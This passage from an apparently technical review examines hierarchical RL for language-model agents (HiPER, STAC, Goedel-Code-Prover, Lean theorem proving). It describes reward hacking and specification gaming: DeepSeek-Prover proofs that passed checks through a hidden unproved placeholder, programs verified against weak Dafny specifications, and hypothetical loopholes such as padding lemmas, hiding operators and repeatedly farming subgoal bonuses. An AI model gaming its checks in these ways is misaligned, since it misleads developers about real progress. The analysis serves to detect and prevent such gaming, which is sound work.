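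Their own cost equals the current option's lead over its best alternative, so it protects the current option from being replaced only while that option is clearly better. In a simulated pinball game where the goal moved partway through training, an agent with this cost succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes, against 18% for one with a fixed cost. They also show that a cost trained to maximise the return would fall to zero, because any positive cost lowers the return, so they had to train theirs on a separate objective.

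The Termination Critic (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) also trains the ending rule on an objective other than the return, in this case an information-theoretic one that favours predictable options. Liu and Jing describe both remedies as stopgaps and leave open whether either can be shown to improve performance.

### Options that last one step

Liu and Jing tested whether options need to last more than one step. They used FourRooms, the 13-by-13 grid on which Bacon and colleagues first showed that an agent with more options reaches the goal faster. A natural explanation for that result is that options allow longer stretches of behaviour.

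They trained agents with one, two, four or eight options. Some agents learned when to end an option, and others ended every option after a single move. They trained each kind with 350 random seeds for 1,000 episodes, in five versions of the grid that differ in how often the agent slips or jumps to a random cell. They then froze the agents and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. The table covers the variant in which every move has the same penalty.

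| Options | Learned ending | Ending after every step | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.2) |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | −0.9 (−7.9 to 6.2) |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | −7.2 (−21.3 to 7.0) |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | −5.1 (−12.8 to 2.6) |

Going from one option to eight made both kinds of agent about eight times faster, even though options in one kind never lasted longer than one move. With 350 seeds and such narrow intervals, this is strong evidence that the benefit of extra options in FourRooms does not come from how long they last.

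Results were less clear on the original version of the task, which gives a reward only at the goal. Liu and Jing counted steps during the last 100 training episodes. Agents that learned when to end an option were 12% to 24% faster with two options, about equal with four, and 11% to 37% slower with eight. Versions with neural networks showed no consistent advantage either way.

They explain the slowdown as a conflict over exploration between the policy over options and the ending rule. In their example, a good option gives a reward of 1 three times in four, and a bad one always gives 0.5. One time in sixteen, the good option's first two tries give nothing, so its estimated value is 0. The policy over options would eventually try it again out of uncertainty, but the ending rule compares the raw estimates and keeps the bad option running. The good option's estimate is therefore never corrected,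 and the agent loses an average of 0.25 per step for as long as it runs. An agent that ends every option immediately loses far less in the long run. The same rule can help when the current option is the best one, which fits its small advantage when there are only two options to explore.

Extra options helped for an unrelated reason: they served as spares when other options got stuck. Under option-critic's original settings, an option commits almost completely to the first action that does slightly better than expected and rarely tries another. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. With eight options, however, all of them were stuck in only 3.9% of cells. When options acted randomly a tenth of the time during training, a single option needed only 36.5 steps, and eight options did worse, at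 85.0.

The experiment uses grid worlds where the agent always sees its exact position, so an option doesn't need to store information. A language-model agent sees only its recent history, and a written subgoal can carry information from one turn to the next. The experiment is therefore a reason to check where a planner's benefit comes from, but only weak evidence that lasting subgoals are useless elsewhere.

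### HiPER's keep-or-switch decision

In HiPER, the model applies the ending rule by writing KEEP or SWITCH at the start of every turn. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one in free text.

In an ALFWorld example from Peng and colleagues, the agent must cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It sets the subgoal of finding and cooling a cup, keeps that subgoal while visiting three countertops, and replaces it once it has the cup. In a WebShop example, the first subgoal restates nearly the whole shopping request, although the prompt forbids this. The second moves the colour to the front of the same sentence, so the switch adds almost nothing to the plan.

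HiPER trains the decision with a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. V_high(s) is the expected return if the model writes a new subgoal in situation s, and V_low(s, o) is the expected return if it continues with subgoal o. The gain from switching is

δ = V_high(s) − V_low(s, o_prev)

where o_prev is the previous subgoal. If β is the probability that the model switches, and q is 1 when it switches and 0 when it keeps, the advantage of its decision is

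(q − β)δ

Suppose V_high is 6, V_low (the value of the old subgoal) is 5 and β is 0.4. Switching then has an advantage of 0.6 and keeping has −0.4. If V_low is 7 instead, the signs reverse. HiPER's update can therefore favour either switching or keeping, whereas option-critic's can favour only ending the option, because V_high is an average over the subgoals the planner might write, while option-critic takes a maximum that includes the current option.

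This removes the built-in drift but often leaves little to guide the decision. If the old subgoal and a new one would lead to the same action, δ is close to zero. HiPER also rescales the advantages in each batch to mean zero and standard deviation one before updating the model, so a batch with only tiny, accidental differences can move the policy about as much as a batch with important ones. This inference from the formula suggests how the decision could drift even under an unbiased estimator.

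Short subgoals also change how the executor learns. HiPER adds up an action's credit over the remaining turns of the current subgoal and uses V_high for everything after that. If the subgoal lasts one turn, the credit shrinks to

r + γV_high(s′) − V_low(s, o)

where r is the reward for that turn, γ is the discount and s′ is the next situation. The executor then depends entirely on the critic's estimate of the next situation, instead of seeing the results of several actions in a row.

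### The penalty for keeping a subgoal

Peng and colleagues worried mainly about the opposite failure, in which one subgoal lasts the whole episode, so they subtracted a small penalty from the reward each time the model chose KEEP. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, success was 76.6% without the penalty and 95.3% with the best penalty, 0.3. Every setting from 0.1 to 0.5 gave more than 90%.

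The penalty is large enough to matter compared with the reward of 10 for finishing a task. The cup example has seven KEEP turns, which would reduce the reward by 2.1 at the best setting. A planner that chose SWITCH every time and reworded the same subgoal would avoid the penalty entirely. HiPER's published reward therefore in effect favors replacing subgoals, although Peng and colleagues describe the planner as learning from outcome-only rewards.

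The HiPER paper reports that subgoal switching became more frequent early in training and then levelled off, as the agent learned to hold a subgoal for several steps. It concludes from this that HiPER did not collapse into switching at every turn. It shows the trend as a curve and gives no final switching rate in the text.

### How often HiPER replaced its subgoals

Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, ran the public HiPER code with smaller models and found that subgoals did collapse. By the end of training with Qwen3-0.6B, HiPER replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn on 55.3% of ALFWorld turns and 59.7% of WebShop turns. The average ALFWorld subgoal lasted 1.70 turns.

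The mean of 1.70 turns combines many one-turn subgoals with a few much longer ones. It implies about 59 subgoals per 100 turns, and about 55 of them lasted one turn. The remaining four or so must cover the other 45 turns, at roughly a dozen turns each. This is a rough calculation from averages over three seeds, but it fits the finding that HiPER kept a stale subgoal on 14.7% of turns.

The label "premature" depends only on the subgoal's age. If the mug is already in front of the agent, "take the mug" needs one action, and replacing it next turn is correct. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that some one-turn subgoals are appropriate. The 55% figure therefore measures how short-lived the subgoals were, and only some of those replacements were mistakes.

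The conflict with Peng and colleagues is hard to settle because the two experiments used different models and rewards. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set the KEEP penalty to zero, which should have made subgoals last longer. The smaller model is a more likely cause of the difference, but neither group tested this.

### Two costs on the decision

Their remedy, STAC, stands for Stable Temporal Abstraction via Constrained Optimization. It adds two costs to the keep-or-switch decision. The short cost is 1 when the model replaces a subgoal that has lasted one turn, and the stale cost is 1 when it keeps a subgoal that has lasted at least eight. The adjusted advantage is

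A_STAC = A_norm − 0.1 c_short − 0.1 c_stale

where A_norm is HiPER's rescaled advantage. The two costs can never apply to the same decision. Since the rescaled advantages have a standard deviation of one, each cost is a small push, but it always points the same way.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues derived STAC from a constrained problem in which the developer sets a limit on each kind of violation and the weights adjust to keep violations within it. Their experiments kept the weights fixed at 0.1, so STAC as tested penalizes violations but doesn't guarantee that they stay within the limits. They chose the eight-turn threshold in advance. Solved ALFWorld tasks had 5.61 phases on average, so a 50-turn episode leaves about nine turns per phase.

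STAC changes only the credit for writing KEEP or SWITCH, leaving the reward, the critic's targets and the credit for subgoals and actions unchanged. A penalty in the reward, like HiPER's, also affects the critic and, through it, the credit for earlier turns.

They tested each cost separately on ALFWorld with Qwen3-0.6B. The success column gives the highest validation score in each run, averaged over three seeds.

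| Training | Premature replacements | Stale subgoals | Mean subgoal length | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | 55.3% | 14.7% | 1.70 turns | 83.3% |
| Short cost only | 8.5% | 18.5% | 4.70 turns | 89.2% |
| Stale cost only | 56.5% | 4.5% | 1.60 turns | 84.1% |
| Both costs | 7.3% | 9.8% | 4.02 turns | 91.4% |

Each cost clearly reduced the failure it targeted. On WebShop, the two together cut premature replacements from 59.7% to 15.1% and stale subgoals from 11.0% to 3.9%, and the average subgoal lasted 2.91 turns. The differences in success between the rows are less certain. The short cost seems to account for most of the gain, but with three seeds the 5.9-point improvement over HiPER could be chance (p = 0.11).

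### The effect on success

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each run lasted 150 updates, and each result below is an average over three seeds. Brackets show the 95% interval for the difference in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Best checkpoint, HiPER → STAC | Gain | Last update, HiPER → STAC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3% → 91.4% | 8.1 (0.3 to 16.0) | 81.5% → 89.3% | 7.8 (−0.3 to 15.9) |
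| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4% → 69.3% | 7.9 (0.7 to 15.1) | 56.5% → 67.5% | 11.0 (2.4 to 19.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 28.6% → 52.1% | 23.5 (10.4 to 36.6) | 17.2% → 40.4% | 23.2 (12.5 to 33.9) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.8% → 17.6% | 15.8 (6.3 to 25.4) | 0.0% → 15.3% | 15.2 (3.8 to 26.7) |

STAC did better in all eight comparisons, but the intervals are wide. The first row is the least reliable because the researchers chose the weight of 0.1 for its success on ALFWorld with Qwen3-0.6B. They reused that weight for the other three rows, so those gains are more convincing.

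The baseline is a bigger problem. In Peng and colleagues' own test, on a different model, HiPER scored 18.7 points lower without the KEEP penalty. Part of STAC's gain may therefore come from restoring some pressure on the decision to keep or replace a subgoal, which HiPER needs to regulate somehow. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues concede that their comparison does not show whether a tuned KEEP penalty, or a simple ban on replacing a subgoal after one turn, would do as well. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in the original study, they found a smaller gain for STAC, 3.9 points for the best checkpoint and 4.7 at the end.

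### Whether the collapse does harm

STAC raised success when it lengthened subgoals, which suggests that short ones do harm. The results support this for at least one of ALFWorld's six task types, Pick Two & Place, where the agent must fetch two objects one after the other. With Qwen3-0.6B, nearly all of the gain came from these tasks, where success rose from 23.1% to 81.1%. An agent that rewrites its subgoal every turn can plausibly lose track of whether it is on the first object or the second. HiPER's average on these tasks is a poor guide to any one run, because its three seeds had a standard deviation of 31 points.

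On the other five types, the two methods differed by 3.2 points or less, and STAC scored higher on only two. On Heat & Place, which has a fixed sequence of steps, HiPER scored 97.0% and STAC scored 97.8%. Very short subgoals apparently did not hurt performance on these tasks.

HiPER also far outperformed flat training, in which the model chooses actions without subgoals, even though HiPER's subgoals lasted less than two turns. With Qwen3-0.6B on ALFWorld, the success rate was 37.5% for GRPO, 59.1% for GiGPO and 83.3% for HiPER. HiPER's lead of 24.2 points over GiGPO is three times what STAC added. In one HiPER seed, only 1.6% of outputs had a valid structure by the end of training, so the system could rarely read the model's keep-or-switch decisions, but the model still succeeded on 81.2% of validation tasks.

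Some of HiPER's advantage comes from its prompt. Peng and colleagues gave the flat methods HiPER's format of decision, subgoal and action, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. Success rose from 68.2% to 81.3% for PPO, a standard method that trains a policy alongside a critic, and from 86.7% to 91.1% for GiGPO. GRPO did not improve. HiPER reached 95.3%. The format has no separate space for reasoning, so a subgoal that lasts one turn may be useful as a short thought before the action, even though it covers only the next step.

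The results with different penalty weights are also consistent with the collapse being partly harmless. As Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 0.4, premature replacements fell steadily from 55.3% to 2.2%. Success rose from 83.3% to a peak of 91.4% at a weight of 0.1, then fell to 87.5%. The differences in success are close to the variation between seeds, but the fall would be expected if some quick replacements are right.

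The collapse probably hurts on tasks where the agent must remember which stage it has reached, and does little harm where the next action is clear from the current observation. Weaker models seem to suffer more, since the gains were larger with Llama-3.2-1B, where STAC also improved results on single-object tasks from 61.5% to 86.4%. However, the replacement rates above come from the Qwen3 runs, so the evidence linking short subgoals to Llama's failures is less direct.

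### Drift without a check to pass

In the STAC experiments, HiPER's reward was the environment's outcome reward minus 0.1 for each malformed output. The system doesn't check subgoals, and the planner earns nothing for setting, finishing or replacing one. An agent that switches subgoals at every turn therefore has degenerate subgoals but is not gaming the reward. The designer also wanted subgoals to last, but the reward didn't measure that.

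The outcome resembles serial collapse in Kimi K2.5, since one level of the agent stops doing its job. HiPER with its KEEP penalty is a less clear case. Replacing a subgoal avoids the penalty, so a planner that reworded the same subgoal every turn would be exploiting the reward. The ablation suggests that a modest penalty helped more than it hurt, but a developer who saw constant switching under that reward should suspect the penalty first.

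Option-critic and HiPER both need a preference for keeping subgoals longer that comes from outside the task reward, such as a deliberation cost or STAC's short cost. Stricter subgoal checks and outcome gating cannot help, because the two methods have neither a subgoal check nor a subgoal reward.

Such a preference is itself a proxy that a planner could learn to exploit. It could avoid both of STAC's penalties by replacing every subgoal after exactly two turns, whatever the task requires. The trained models did not do this. On ALFWorld the median subgoal lasted 3.03 turns, 27% still lasted one turn, and a tenth lasted more than about eight. But a subgoal that lasts may still have no effect, since the model could keep the same sentence for four turns while choosing its actions from the observation alone. Zhang and colleagues detected lazy executors by hiding one step and measuring how much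 the next prediction changed. A developer could hide the subgoal instead to test whether it affects the model's actions.

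## Goedel-Code-Prover: scoring how a proof is broken into lemmas

HiPER has no rule for deciding whether a subgoal was worth setting. Formal proof suits such a rule better, because software can check every step. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to break a theorem about a computer program into lemmas, smaller statements that together prove the theorem. They rewarded the planner with a score computed from the lemmas before anyone had proved them.

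### Lemmas as subgoals in Lean

One of the self-play systems above used the proof language Lean. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, explain that a theorem starts as a single goal, and commands called tactics close the goal or replace it with simpler ones. At the end, a small core program called the kernel checks the whole proof. Lean also has a placeholder, written "sorry", that lets a user state a lemma now and prove it later.

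Each theorem in Li and colleagues' paper concerns a program, a precondition on its input and a postcondition on its output. In their main example, the input is a list of integers in which one number appears once and all the others appear twice. The theorem states that the program returns the number that appears once for every such list.

The planner writes lemmas with placeholders for their proofs, then writes a complete proof of the theorem that relies on them. In the example, the finished proof relies mainly on two lemmas. One states that the program returns a number that appears once, and the other states that all the other numbers in the list appear twice. Proving the first requires another lemma about what the program returns when it scans only part of the list. The proof has six lemmas and more than 130 lines.

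A single model with eight billion parameters acts as both planner and executor. The planner repeatedly takes the most complex open statement and splits it. According to Li and colleagues' project page, it proposes several splits at once and keeps the one with the highest score. It stops after 128 rounds, or when another split would leave more than 32 lemmas open. The executor then tries to prove each lemma, reading Lean's error messages and revising its attempt up to 128 times.

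### Useless lemmas that a simple reward would pay for

Lean can automatically check whether the planner's lemmas imply the theorem. But a simple reward for passing this check, perhaps with a bonus for each lemma, would also reward at least three kinds of useless decomposition.

- The planner restates the theorem as its own lemma. The theorem then follows in one line, and the executor faces the original problem again.
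- The planner states a false lemma, such as "every list is empty". A false statement can contradict a known fact, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem follows too.
- The planner adds lemmas that the proof never uses, such as 1 + 1 = 2. The theorem still follows from the others, and each extra lemma collects the bonus.

A false lemma cannot lead Lean to certify a false theorem, because the executor would have to prove the lemma first. But the planner would already have received its reward, and the executor would waste its search budget on a lemma that can't be proved. Developers could withhold the reward until the executor has proved every lemma (outcome gating), but that requires a long proof search for every decomposition. Li and colleagues instead wanted a score that takes little compute and is informative before the proof is complete.

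### The two checks and the reduction ratio

The score for a theorem G and lemmas L₁ to Lₖ is

S = v × r

where v is 1 if the decomposition passes two checks and 0 if it fails either.

The first check requires Lean to accept the planner's proof that the lemmas imply the theorem, and that proof must use every lemma. The second check, quickcheck, searches for counterexamples by trying up to 1,000 random inputs on each lemma. It rejects the decomposition if any lemma fails on one of them.

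The reduction ratio r measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem. A custom Lean command counts the operators in a statement, including logical connectives, quantifiers such as "for all", arithmetic and operations that build data structures. It ignores variable names and type annotations. Li and colleagues call the total the operator footprint, d. They combine the footprints of the lemmas into one number and compare it with the theorem's:

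d̄ = T log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T))

r = max(0, 1 − d̄/d(G))

When the smoothing temperature T is close to zero, d̄ equals the footprint of the largest lemma. A higher T gives more weight to the smaller lemmas and to the number of lemmas.

In the paper's example, a theorem with a footprint of 18 becomes two lemmas with footprints of 7 and 8. With T = 1, d̄ is log(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.31, and r is 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54. If the planner restates the theorem as a lemma, d̄ is 18 and the ratio brings the score to 0. The two checks alone would allow the restatement, because a true theorem implies itself and has no counterexample.

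Quickcheck is the weakest of these defences because it only tests a sample of inputs. A lemma that is false for one random input in a thousand would pass 1,000 trials about 37% of the time. Inputs that violate a lemma's conditions don't test it, and a random list rarely meets a condition such as having exactly one unpaired number. A planner could therefore earn a reward for a false lemma whose exceptions are rare, at least until the executor fails to prove it.

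### Padding and hidden operators

The score has two possible loopholes that Li and colleagues did not test. The first is padding, where the planner adds a trivial lemma with a footprint of 1 and mentions it once in the proof so that it passes the check for use. The table applies the formula to several decompositions of the 18-operator theorem.

| Lemma footprints | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
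| 18 (theorem restated) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 and 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 7, 8 and one trivial lemma | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 7, 8 and ten trivial lemmas | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0 |

At T = 1, the first trivial lemma lowers the score by about 0.00004, and ten trivial lemmas lower it by about 0.0004. A higher temperature penalises padding more, but it also penalises useful splits more. At T = 10, the original split into 7 and 8 keeps little more than a third of its score.

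Li and colleagues do not give their value of T, so the size of the penalty in practice is unknown. On the benchmarks, the average score before normalisation ranged from 185 to 437, which suggests footprints much larger than 18. At that scale, a temperature of 1 would make the score depend almost entirely on the largest lemma.

Padding a proof with trivial lemmas never raises the score, so training does not directly encourage it. The padding resembles the twenty idle subagents in the Kimi K2.5 example, which added no critical steps. But trivial lemmas use up the executor's time and some of the 32 places for open lemmas. Verified proofs on one benchmark averaged 17 lemmas, but that average does not show how many were necessary.

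The second loophole is to move operators into a new definition. For example, the planner could define a property called "Good" that takes 15 operators to write out, then state the lemma "the list is Good". If only the operators in the lemma's own statement are counted, its footprint is close to zero, though it is as hard to prove as it would be with the definition written out.

The counter must expand some definitions, since the theorem in the list example states only that a named postcondition holds and would otherwise have almost no operators. Li and colleagues also remark that program postconditions often "unfold into many program operators". A planner could earn a high score by hiding operators inside new definitions if the counter expands only the original problem's definitions, but not if it also expands the planner's. The prompt asks the planner for helper lemmas and a main theorem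 and does not mention new definitions, which makes this trick less likely but does not rule it out.

More simply, a planner could earn a high score without a new definition by concentrating the difficulty in one short lemma, because some short statements are extremely hard to prove. The footprint measures a statement's length and structure, which are only statistically linked to its difficulty.

### Different training for planner and executor

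Li and colleagues built about 5,000 training problems from two public collections of programming tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated them into Lean. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 281,000 examples of decomposition and 151,000 examples of proving lemmas, all generated by larger models. They kept a decomposition only if its score was above zero, and a proof only if Lean accepted it.

They then trained the planner for 100 steps with GRPO, comparing eight decompositions of each theorem. The executor tried to prove each new lemma, and if it failed within a fixed number of attempts, a stronger outside model wrote the proof. They trained the executor to imitate the successful proofs, without a reward. They also added the lemmas to the pool of training problems, so the planner supplied some of its own future tasks, as a self-play proposer does.

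Li and colleagues treat the roles differently because their rewards vary differently within a group. A proof attempt either succeeds or fails, so all the attempts in a group would often get the same reward. If the executor proves a hard lemma 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about two groups out of three, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Decomposition scores vary continuously, so nearly every group contains a useful comparison. If one model were trained on both rewards, the decomposition updates would dominate and the model would stop getting better at proving.

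Another way to address sparse rewards is to give credit for parts of a proof. Kim and Yun use Lean's error reports to score each tactic. If a proof fails, the tactics before the first error receive one value, and the failed tactic and everything after it receive another. With this training, a seven-billion-parameter prover solved 59.2% of the MiniF2F competition problems, up from 56.7%, but did not improve on the harder ProofNet set (19.0% against 19.1%). Kim and Yun acknowledge that a tactic can be correct without helping to finish the proof, so this scoring could also reward harmless but unhelpful steps.

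Goedel-Code-Prover's planner reward does not depend on the executor, so a weak executor cannot make an easy, useless subgoal more attractive, as it did in the mug example. The disadvantage is that the planner never learns from its reward which lemmas the executor can prove, and the approach relies on the operator footprint to predict this.

### How well the score predicts a proof

Li and colleagues tested that prediction on Verina, a set of 189 introductory programming problems with specifications. Problems with lower unnormalised scores, meaning simpler lemmas, were much more likely to be fully proved. The AUROC was 0.903, so a randomly chosen proved problem had a lower score than a randomly chosen unproved one about 90% of the time.

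This is good evidence that small lemmas are associated with provable theorems, but weaker evidence for the training reward. Easy problems probably have shorter theorems and so shorter lemmas, which would produce a strong correlation even if the choice of decomposition did not matter. GRPO compares eight decompositions of the same theorem, so the relevant test is whether the higher-scoring ones lead to more proofs.

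The score also misses some useful decompositions. Li and colleagues computed the reduction ratio for 32 theorems that people had already proved through lemmas.

| Type of theorem | Theorems | Ratio above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Program correctness | 14 | 9 |
| Type safety of programming languages | 3 | 0 |
| Structural and categorical results | 5 | 0 |
| Pure mathematics | 10 | 0 |

The score would rate 23 of the 32 decompositions as worthless, even though they were useful by definition, having helped a person complete a proof. One likely reason is that mathematicians often prove something more general than they need, and the general statement can contain more operators. Li and colleagues conclude that the ratio suits program correctness but is not a general measure of a good decomposition. Even on program correctness, 5 of the 14 theorems scored zero, so a planner trained on the ratio would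 have no incentive to find decompositions like those.

### What reinforcement learning added

Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 problems across three benchmarks: 68.8% on Verina, 54.0% on Clever and 62.3% on AlgoVeri. The best competing system, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8%. The comparison did not equalise computing power, since the competitors wrote up to 128 complete proofs per problem, while Goedel-Code-Prover searched for up to 30 minutes per run. Quickcheck found counterexamples to 47 of the benchmark theorems, so Goedel-Code-Prover proved about 70% of the rest.

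To find out which role mattered, Li and colleagues replaced the planner and executor with other models on Verina.

| Planner | Executor | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Trained model | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Trained model | 59.2% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 68.8% |

Decomposition alone accounts for a large part of the gain. The trained planner also helped an executor it had never been paired with, much as EAGLET's plans helped GPT-4.1. This is reasonable evidence that its lemmas are useful and not just high-scoring. With the same executor, the trained planner beat GPT-5.2-Pro by 3.8 points, or about seven problems.

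The trained model in this table received both supervised and reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues compared it separately with a version that received only supervised training. Each column gives the number of independent runs allowed per problem, and a problem counts as solved if at least one run succeeds.

| Training | 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs | 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.9% | 44.9% | 53.9% | 66.1% |
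| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 46.0% | 57.1% | 68.8% |
| Gain in points | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Reinforcement learning increased the number of problems solved at every budget, by two to six out of 189. The results at different budgets are not independent tests, and Li and colleagues note that a single training run cannot establish statistical significance. They credit most of the performance to the search and the supervised training.

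The small gain limits what this case can show about degenerate subgoals. Over all of training, the average unnormalised score fell from 282 to 185 on Verina, from 437 to 329 on Clever and from 271 to 196 on AlgoVeri, so the planner learned to write lemmas with fewer operators. These figures do not separate supervised from reinforcement learning, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the reward, or whether the improvement led to more proofs. Li and colleagues also did not train a planner on the simple reward, which would have shown how often the useless decompositions appear without the score.

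The rejection rates show that the checks are necessary even for the trained planner. Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of individual decompositions because the planner's proof of the theorem from its lemmas failed. Quickcheck found a false lemma in 32% to 46% of complete runs. These rates do not show that the planner was exploiting the reward, since a model can write a false lemma by mistake, but many of these lemmas would have been rewarded without quickcheck.

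### Proofs that pass the check without proving anything

The executor's proof of a subgoal passes if Lean accepts it, which is a stricter check than any in the earlier cases. The check still depends on the software around Lean's kernel. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) studies DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes whole Lean proofs, on 659 university competition problems from PutnamBench. Some of the model's proofs compiled and passed the usual scan for the word "sorry" but still depended on an unproved placeholder.

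According to Vamshi and Yang, DeepSeek's technical report first described the trick and traced it to a flaw in Lean 4.9.0. Under certain conditions, one of Lean's search commands could leave a step unproved without the normal warning. Vamshi and Yang found that their setup still accepted such proofs, though it used Lean 4.15.0. The kernel recorded that these proofs depended on the placeholder, but the evaluation software did not check for this.

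Vamshi and Yang audited every compiled proof by using Lean to list the assumptions the proof depends on. The table compares sampling independent whole proofs with their tree search, in which the same model first proposes subgoals.

| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Whole proofs, 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
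| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Making four times as many attempts at whole proofs appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of those solutions was real. The search produced more false proofs in total, but at 128 attempts the audit removed about the same share from each method, 44% and 43%. Vamshi and Yang likewise do not attribute the false proofs to the search. The counts come from one run each, so small differences mean little.

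The same audit found no such proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, or on three other benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang suggest that DeepSeek's model knows too little about the material in the two physics benchmarks to build the surrounding proof that the trick needs.

The behaviour has been called reward hacking. It is clearly specification gaming, because the proofs are scored as correct but prove nothing. DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning on Lean's verdicts, so it probably learned the behaviour during that training, but an audit of finished proofs cannot confirm this without proofs from earlier in training.

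Vamshi and Yang recommend a kernel-level check of each proof's recorded assumptions whenever a prover's results improve suspiciously under search. Listing the assumptions takes one extra command, so a developer could reasonably do it for every proof. Li and colleagues apply a similar rule when they score benchmarks, accepting only proofs that rest on three standard axioms. If their training data passed through a weaker check, a proof with a hidden placeholder could end up among those the executor imitates, even though the executor has no reward to hack.

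Auditing assumptions does not help when the theorem is too weak. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language that automatically verifies a program against its specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from weak specifications. For example, if a specification requires only a sorted output, Dafny would verify a program that always returns an empty list, even though that program is useless.

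Tan removed the underspecified and vulnerable tasks and trained again, this time letting the model revise its work after the verifier's feedback. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and training differ between the two experiments, so the smaller rise does not measure how much of the first rise came from hacking. Goedel-Code-Prover avoids this loophole because its model writes only the proof, with the program and specification already fixed.

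## Executors that collect subgoal rewards without progress

Some of DeepSeek's Lean proofs passed their check although they proved nothing. Even when the check makes no mistakes, an executor can collect subgoal rewards without progress if it can earn the same reward more than once.

### A bonus for opening the fridge

Suppose an executor earns a reward of 1 for putting a cooled mug in the cabinet. Cooling the mug requires opening the fridge, so the developer adds a bonus of 0.1 each time the executor does so. The executor can then earn 2.0, twice the task reward, by opening and closing the fridge 20 times without moving the mug.

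A step limit caps the total subgoal reward an executor can collect but does not remove the incentive to collect it without making progress. In this invented example, an attempt lasts at most 50 actions, and finishing the task takes 16 of them, including one that opens the fridge.

| Behaviour | Bonuses | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task at once | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Open and close the fridge for 50 actions | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
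| Open and close it for 34 actions, then finish | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

An executor earns the highest total reward by wasting 34 actions and then doing the task. A developer who watched only the success rate would see nothing wrong. But an executor that succeeds with probability p earns 1.8 + p on average this way, so if p is below 0.7, it earns more by staying at the fridge. Weak executors are therefore again the most vulnerable to collecting subgoal rewards without progress.

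A smaller bonus helps only partly. If the bonus is below about 0.04, the executor earns more by finishing at once than by never finishing. It still earns more by delaying the finish, unless training discounts later rewards enough to cancel that gain.

### Paying for changes in progress

The potential-based reward that would stop the racing boat from profiting by its loop also works here. Ng, Harada and Russell proposed the method, potential-based shaping, in 1999. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, restate it for agents that combine a language-model planner with a separately trained executor. With Φ(s) as the score, or potential, of state s, the reward for moving from s to s′ gains this term:

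F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the fridge example, let the potential be 0.1 when the fridge is open and 0 when it is closed. With a discount factor of γ = 1, opening the fridge gives a reward of 0.1 and closing it gives −0.1. Twenty rounds of opening and closing it give a total of 2.0 − 2.0 = 0.

The cancellation holds for any sequence of states. Adding up the discounted terms over an attempt of T steps leaves only the two ends:

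γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The executor cannot change the starting state s₀. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks towards zero as the attempt gets longer. Every policy's return then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Real attempts stop after a limited number of steps, so part of the final term remains. With γ = 1, an executor that stops with the fridge open keeps a reward of 0.1, though it can collect this only once. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every attempt removes the remaining reward.

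Hounwanou and colleagues checked the theorem on a problem with three states and two actions. They calculated the return of all four possible policies under four potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards. The same policy was best each time, although its return ranged from −5.05 to 1.40. This confirms the algebra but does not measure how quickly an agent would learn. Hounwanou and colleagues accept that a poor potential can slow learning.

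### Wrong judgments of completion

The theorem holds even if Φ is badly wrong, but it does not cover errors in judging whether a subgoal is complete. In Hounwanou and colleagues' design, the executor moves on to the next subgoal when a separate check passes. The check can be an event recorded by the environment, a trained classifier or a language model. If the check for "heat the mug" passes when the microwave runs empty, the executor moves on to "put the mug in the cabinet" with a cold mug. If the developer also adds a fixed bonus for every passed check, that bonus is not a difference in potential, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

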